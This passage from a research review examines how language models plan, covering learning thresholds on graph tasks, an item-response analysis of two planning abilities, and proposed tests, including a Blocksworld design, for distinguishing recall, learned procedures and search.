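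This sudden drop probably happens because training rewarded only a correct final answer. To find the first node on the right path, the model has to trace the whole path back from the target. Tracing only part of the path is not rewarded, so the model has no partial success to learn from.

Once a model had learned a method, however, its accuracy fell gradually as the graphs got deeper. Models trained on shallower graphs could handle deeper ones without more training, up to eight steps in the best case. Many of their mistakes were close to correct. In 95% of its errors, Qwen2.5-7B picked a node on the right path but did not trace the path all the way back to its start.

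So the same task produced a sharp threshold in what models could learn and a gradual decline in how well they used what they learned. The models that failed to learn were guessing, so this threshold was real, unlike the apparent ones that come from scoring. But it depended on how the models were trained. In earlier work that the researchers cite, small models trained on shallow and deep graphs together learned to look at least 15 steps ahead.

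### Two planning abilities

A model can also fail a planning problem because it lacks an ability the problem requires. In July 2026, Huang, Zhang and colleagues looked for such abilities in the results of a 1,040-question test, described in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. The questions cover parts of planning rather than whole plans. Some ask which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or where a given plan first goes wrong. Others ask for an action that can never become possible, or for a fact that must hold at some point in every valid plan.

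The researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = σ(θ − b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is ability and b is difficulty. The chance of success is 50% when they are equal and about 88% when ability is two units higher.

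Huang and colleagues compared versions with one to four abilities. By two standard measures that penalise complexity, the best version had two abilities whose chances are multiplied:

P = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

Multiplying the two abilities means that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. A version that added them, allowing one to compensate for the other, predicted the answers only slightly better than a single ability did. A version that multiplied four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better than the version with two, so the choice of two is partly a preference for simplicity.

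The researchers call one ability operational reasoning, which means working out which actions are possible and what they change. The other, structural enumeration, means working out what can or must happen across all the situations that could arise. Structural enumeration is closer to search because it involves considering many possibilities that the question does not list.

The tested models came from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families and had up to 27 billion parameters. The table shows how each ability changed with model size and with written reasoning.

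| Change | Operational ability | Structural ability |
|---|---|---|
| One unit increase in the logarithm of model size | +4.34 | +0.07 |
| Reasoning before answering, compared with answering directly | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning with files for notes, compared with answering directly | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models and written reasoning improved operational ability a great deal. Structural ability hardly changed with size and was slightly lower with written reasoning.

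### How steady improvement can look like failure

The multiplied formula shows how steady improvement in one ability can fail to show up in the results. Suppose operational ability rises in equal steps while structural ability stays the same. The model meets the structural demands of a problem 95% of the time when they are light and 5% of the time when they are heavy.

| Operational ability minus difficulty | Chance of meeting the operational demands | Success with light structural demands | Success with heavy structural demands |
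|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 2% | 0.1% |
| −2 | 12% | 11% | 0.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 2 | 88% | 84% | 4% |
| 4 | 98% | 93% | 5% |

The model meets the operational demands half the time in the third row and almost always in the last. But its success rate on the structurally demanding problems rises only from 2% to 5%, which most people would read as continued failure.

The strongest model in the table solves 93% of one kind of problem and 5% of the other. If problems become structurally harder as they grow, its success will fall from nearly perfect to nearly zero, even if it tracks the effects of actions as reliably as before. How sudden the fall looks depends on how quickly the structural difficulty increases from one size to the next.

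Accuracy fell more gradually in the real results. Huang and colleagues sorted 800 questions into four equal groups by structural difficulty. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B answered 99%, 89%, 54.5% and 5.5% correctly, from easiest group to hardest. Some decline was bound to appear because the researchers estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, but the middle groups show that accuracy did not drop straight from near 100% to near zero.

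They also gave this model information it might have failed to work out, to test whether that was what it lacked. On questions about which facts can ever become true, a complete list of those facts raised accuracy from about 55% to 70%, but a partial list lowered it to 37%. When the model had to write a program to produce the information, it scored 35%, mostly because its programs described the problem incorrectly or missed possibilities.

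This suggests that the model could use a list of possibilities better than it could produce one. But when it had to name an action that can never become possible, giving it a list of every action that can become possible raised its accuracy only from 7% to 10%. Trouble producing the list therefore does not fully explain the weakness.

Models' internal activity may contain information about whether an answer is valid that their own judgments don't reflect. Huang and colleagues trained probes to predict from the internal activity of Qwen models whether a proposed answer was valid. The probes were right 66% of the time, while the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. Part of this gap may come from what the probes learned from labelled examples during training.

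The analysis does not include the largest models, which may have better structural ability. Corrêa and colleagues' results are limited evidence that this ability remains a weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the planner LAMA overall but not at Sokoban, where one bad push can make the goal unreachable.

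## Which tests could tell step-by-step reasoning from recall?

Outsiders can rarely see inside the strongest models, so they mostly have to choose revealing problems and compare the answers. Changing the names in a puzzle or altering the puzzle itself can reveal a recalled answer, but seldom distinguishes a learned procedure from search. The table lists five other tests that could help, with the results to expect if a model relies on recall, follows a learned procedure with occasional slips, or searches.

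| Test | Recall | Procedure with slips | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start from an unusual midpoint | Fails, or gives the plan for the usual start | Succeeds if the procedure covers that position | Succeeds |
| Supply a correct or corrupted intermediate result | Ignores both | Uses both, unless it checks them | Uses both, unless it checks them |
| Make the usual method wasteful, or require a detour | The usual plan, or failure | Valid but long plans; may get stuck if a detour is necessary | Shorter plans, with more reasoning |
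| Cut the reasoning short | Equally good answers at every cut | The finished part grows steadily | A plan that gets shorter, or nothing until a sudden solution |
| Give people and models the same conditions | Results depend on which problems each has met | Help with tracking the position reduces mistakes | Extra time helps more than tracking |

### Starting from an unusual midpoint

A memorised plan is useless from a position it never passes through. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, each disk can be on any of the three pegs, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 legal arrangements. The shortest solution from the usual start passes through only 256 of them. A model that relies on recall should fail on most of the others, or write out the moves for the usual start.

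A general procedure for the Tower of Hanoi works from any arrangement. It takes the disks from largest to smallest and, for each one in the wrong place, first moves all the smaller disks out of the way. But a model may have learned only the routine that starts with every disk on one peg. It would then fail from unusual midpoints, as would a model that recalls a memorized solution, so failure doesn't show which of the two happened. Success from those midpoints is evidence against recall, but it doesn't show whether the model searched for a solution or followed the general procedure.

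*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes a weaker test that uses Tower of Hanoi problems with every combination of start and goal peg. The pegs are interchangeable, so changing the combination is close to renaming the pegs. A good test would also need many midpoints, because Pushkin and Abbé found that the same step can be hard from one starting point and easy from another.

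The nearest existing evidence comes from *FINEREASON* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which tested models on single positions from four puzzles: Sudoku, graph colouring, the Game of 24 (making 24 from four numbers) and logic grids (matching people and attributes using clues). A program explored each puzzle by trying moves and backing out of dead ends, and the researchers sampled 500 positions per puzzle. In one task, models had to judge whether a position could still lead to a solution. In the other, they had to make the next move, which meant going forward from a solvable position and undoing the last move at a dead end.

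| Puzzle | o1: judgement | o1: next move | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: judgement | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 81.0% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 48.8% |
| Graph colouring | 94.6% | 65.0% | 92.6% | 46.4% |
| Game of 24 | 97.4% | 86.6% | 96.0% | 48.6% |
| Logic grids | 88.8% | 77.6% | 89.0% | 51.4% |

Few of these half-finished positions probably appear in training data, so the good judgements are evidence against recall. The logic grid scores are less impressive than they look, because 406 of the 500 positions were dead ends and a model that called every position a dead end would have scored 81%.

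On Sudoku, most models were much better at moving forward than at undoing a move, even though the prompt identified which positions were dead ends. A procedure that never backtracks would produce this weakness. But some errors only broke the instructions, such as when models sometimes undid a digit and immediately tried another, which is a sensible way to solve a Sudoku. These models are also about two years old, and the puzzles mostly require finding a set of values rather than a sequence of actions.

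### Reusing correct and corrupted results

One test is to give a model a half-completed Blocksworld plan, tell it where every block is now, and ask it to finish. A model that follows a procedure or searches should use this information and so need less reasoning than if it started again, whereas a model that recalls the whole plan gains little from it.

If the note is wrong about one block, a model that relies on it will write a plan that fits the false arrangement. Researchers can work out that plan in advance and so distinguish this error from an unrelated mistake. A correct plan is harder to interpret, because the model may have recalled it or may have checked the note against the original problem.

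This ambiguity affects the results in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026). The researchers altered models' own reasoning traces at five points, for example by adding a wrong step or a made-up mathematical fact, and sampled eight continuations each time. The nine models usually still reached the right answer, though less reliably after early changes. Recall could explain some of this, because the researchers used only problems that every model had already solved. But when another model paraphrased the traces, expressions of doubt such as "wait" became rarer and accuracy fell, which suggests the models often recovered by checking.

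Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reuse more directly in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, published in October. They gave models pairs of maths problems and varied what the prompt for the second problem included about the first. These are the average success rates of four DeepSeek models on the second problem:

| Information about the first problem | Second problem solved |
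|---|---|
| None | 36.2% |
| Its answer | 57.2% |
| Its reasoning and answer | 58.3% |

The two problems were mathematically unrelated, so the first answer could not help to solve the second, even though the gap looks like a large benefit from reuse. The prompts also contained different instructions, which may account for the gap, and Liu and colleagues do not attribute it to the first answer. A proper test would use problems that need the earlier result, keep the instructions the same and change only whether that result is correct.

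Liu and colleagues also calculate how reliable the reused results must be. Suppose a system checks each result in a chain of N steps, retries when the check rejects one, and keeps the first that passes. Let α be the chance that a result it keeps is wrong, and δ the acceptable chance of failing the whole task. If no later step repairs a mistake, success requires

α < 1 − (1 − δ)^(1/N)

For a 100-step plan to succeed 95% of the time, only about one kept result in 2,000 can be wrong. Retrying doesn't lower α, because it only gives the system more chances to pass the same check. A test for long plans should therefore measure both how often a model accepts corrupted results and how often it uses correct ones.

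### Wasteful methods and necessary detours

If the usual method works but takes unnecessary steps, a model that follows it should produce valid plans that are predictably longer than they need to be. A model that searches for the shortest plan should find shorter ones. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) applies this idea to equations. The study gives models examples that require a longer method, then counts the steps they take on equations where the same numbers appear on both sides, which allows a shortcut.

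Short plans may still come from a better procedure, and plans with unnecessary steps don't rule out an ability to search unless the prompt asked for the shortest plan.

Sliding puzzles that require a detour could test whether a model always moves some tile closer to its place, because such a model will get stuck when it first has to move a tile away. Researchers could pair a board that needs a detour with one that doesn't, keeping their shortest solutions equally long. A model that searches should solve both, probably with more reasoning on the board that needs a detour. However, the common method of placing tiles row by row includes detours as standard steps, so a model that had learned it would also solve both.

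### Interrupting people who solve anagrams

If a model builds its plan step by step, stopping it halfway should leave useful partial progress. Psychologists look for such progress in people with a method called speed-accuracy decomposition, which Meyer, Osman and colleagues (1988) explain in *Modern Mental Chronometry*.

The method mixes two kinds of trial. On regular trials, people answer when they are ready. On signal trials, a tone may interrupt them, and they must then guess at once. They don't know in advance which kind they will get, so they start both the same way.

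Plotting accuracy against the time of the tone would be misleading, because averaging over trials can make sudden solutions look like steady progress. The method corrects for this by removing the answers that people had already worked out. In simplified form,

g = (a − f × c) / (1 − f)

Here a is accuracy on signal trials, f is the share of those trials on which people finish before they have to guess, and c is the accuracy of the finished answers. The result, g, is the accuracy of the guesses. Researchers estimate f and c using the regular trials.

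Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions and get 70% right on signal trials. If they finish in time on 40% of those trials and get 95% of them right, then their accuracy on the other 60% is g = (0.70 − 0.38) / 0.60, or about 53%. This is barely better than chance, so people knew almost nothing about the answer until they had finished.

Most studies using the method found more partial progress than that. When people had to decide whether a string of letters was a word, for example, their guesses improved steadily to nearly 85% correct. But in two experiments with anagrams, Smith and Kounios (1996), in *Sudden Insight*, found that people had little or no partial information before they reached the solution, unlike in all previous studies using the method.

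So people can be all-or-none in how they reach a solution, as well as in their final scores. This doesn't show whether they recall the solution or search for it, because someone solving an anagram might try many orders of the letters and get no closer until one forms a word.

### Interrupting a model's reasoning

A model's reasoning time can be measured in tokens instead of seconds. Researchers let the model write a full reasoning trace, cut copies of the trace at set points, and have it answer immediately from each one. Its answers should be equally good at every cut if it recalls the plan, but a model that works through the plan in order should have more of it ready at later cuts. A model that searches might find no plan until late in the trace, or it might find a long plan and then improve it. *LexiCon* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1 looking for a valid plan first and then trying to shorten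 it.

Researchers can see whether a trace already contains an answer, so they do not need to estimate f. But they should count a trace as finished when the first complete solution appears, which may be long before the trace ends. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) found many ineffective steps in over half of the samples. This could help explain why, in *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), models still reached nearly half of their originally correct answers when only the first quarter of the trace was kept.

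Evidence from other tasks broadly fits the predictions. *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (2025) measured how much of a trace models needed before their answer stopped changing. For factual questions, models most often needed almost none of it. They typically needed about 80% for maths problems and about 90% for harder maths and science.

Forced answers can overstate or understate how far a model had got when its reasoning was cut. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes continued to reason inside the answer after an early cut, making the answer up to ten times longer. This would exaggerate their earlier progress. A cut trace can also confuse a model. In *Broken Chains* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with its reasoning cut at half the usual number of tokens, but 53% with no reasoning at all.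 *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model to read the cut traces and choose the answer. With a limit of 1,500 tokens, this model scored 8.6 percentage points higher on the interrupted questions than the forced answers did.

Tests of planning also need a graded score, because half a plan scores zero under a pass-or-fail rule. Zhang, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) used one for trip planning in *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data*. They cut reasoning traces off at 100 to 800 tokens and counted how many of the trip's requirements each answer met. GPT-4o met 55.7% of them at 800 tokens and 55.1% on average over all the cuts, so its partial credit hardly grew with more reasoning. A test therefore has to include answers given with no reasoning, to show how much credit a model gets without it.

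Another control compares continuing a reasoning trace that was cut short with starting again. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, tested this with two small models on 89 maths problems, using the same total number of tokens either way. Continuing did better in all nine cases with an exact match, so the partial traces had saved work. But they rarely made an otherwise unsolvable problem solvable. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem had a partial trace that gave a large advantage a fresh start of 4,096 tokens could not replace.

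Bulut also took 148 partial traces that had each led to both right and wrong answers in four attempts, and ran each one four more times. After eight attempts, 55 of them still had three to five successes. Many partial traces therefore gave the model an intermediate chance of reaching the right answer, which is hard to reconcile with a single sudden breakthrough.

### The same conditions for people and models

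Giving people and models the same problems, aids and scoring would make their results comparable, but equal scores would not show that they used the same method. Changing one aid at a time would give better evidence of the method. A display that updates after every move should help a person or model that follows a sound procedure but loses track of the position. It should do little for a model that recalls a plan for a different problem. For a person or model that searches ahead, the display would help less than extra time, because it doesn't show positions that are only imagined.

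### A design for Blocksworld

Several of these tests could fit into one experiment. Each problem would contain ten copies of one task, with different blocks in each copy. The prompt would list the facts in random order and ask for the shortest plan. There would be three tasks:

- **Rotate:** move the bottom block of a nine-block tower to the top and keep the others in order.
- **Reverse:** turn a nine-block tower upside down.
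- **Swap:** two blocks sit on one base and six on another. Each group has to move to the other base, in reverse order.

The table compares two procedures against the shortest plan. Direct placement moves a block straight to its final position if that position is ready, and otherwise puts it on the table.

| Task | Table-first | Direct placement | Shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate | 320 actions | 320 | 320 |
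| Reverse | 320 | 180 | 180 |
| Swap | 320 | 200 to 280 | 200 |

In the swap task, neither group can reach its new base until the other has moved. Setting the pair down on the table first takes 20 actions per copy, while setting the six down first takes 28. A model that used direct placement and chose at random which tower to move first would average 240 actions over the ten copies.

A model could also find the shortest plan by following the rule "clear the shorter tower first". To detect this, half of the swap problems would have six spare blocks on top of each pair, and all six would belong on the table at the end. The pair's tower would then be the taller one, but clearing it first would still save eight actions per copy.

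With 20 problems per task and 20 attempts at each, a model would make 1,200 attempts. If it made errors at 0.215% per action, the constant rate that best fits Gemini 3 Pro's Grand Challenge results, it would complete about half of its 320-action plans. If those errors were independent, all but about one in 400 problems would have between 4 and 16 successes.

A program would check each copy separately as well as the whole plan. At the same error rate, the model would solve about 93% of the copies, and about 72% of its failed plans would have exactly one faulty copy. If the failed plans had many faulty copies, independent slips would not explain the failures well. The program would also record the length of every correct copy, so a plan with one faulty copy would still count towards the measure of efficiency.

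For models that allow it, researchers would cut each reasoning trace at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way to its first complete plan and force the model to answer at each point. They would compare these answers with answers given without reasoning and with fresh starts that used the same total number of tokens. A model that worked through the copies in order should have about two, four, six and eight of them ready at the four cuts. Wu and colleagues could not cut traces this way on closed models because the interfaces do not support it.

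People could do the same tasks with one copy per problem. Each copy takes at most 32 actions by the table-first method, or 44 with the spare blocks. Changing the names and the order of the facts would create new problems of nearly equal difficulty. Models would also have to solve single copies, with the same display and scoring.

| Account | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Recall | The model solves most of the new problems, but only with its reasoning, and has more copies ready at later cuts |
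| Procedure with slips | Swap plans are close to the shortest length with and without spare blocks, or some problems fail on almost all 20 attempts |
| Search | Reverse plans take about 320 actions, or swap plans average about 240 without spare blocks |

A model that keeps failing the same problem could still be following a procedure with one unreliable step. Long plans would be evidence against effective search, although a model might compare a few options and choose badly. Before the experiment, researchers could simulate each kind of model to see how often they could identify it correctly from its scores. In *The Robustness and Applicability of Speed-Accuracy Decomposition*, Smith, Kounios and Osterhout recommend similar simulations for speed-accuracy studies.

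The rotate task can't distinguish a procedure from search, because both lead to the same 320 actions, so it is mainly useful for measuring slips. Even the swap task can't rule out every procedure. A model could have learned to count the blocks in each tower that would have to move twice and clear the tower with fewer of them, which gives the shortest plan with or without the spare blocks.
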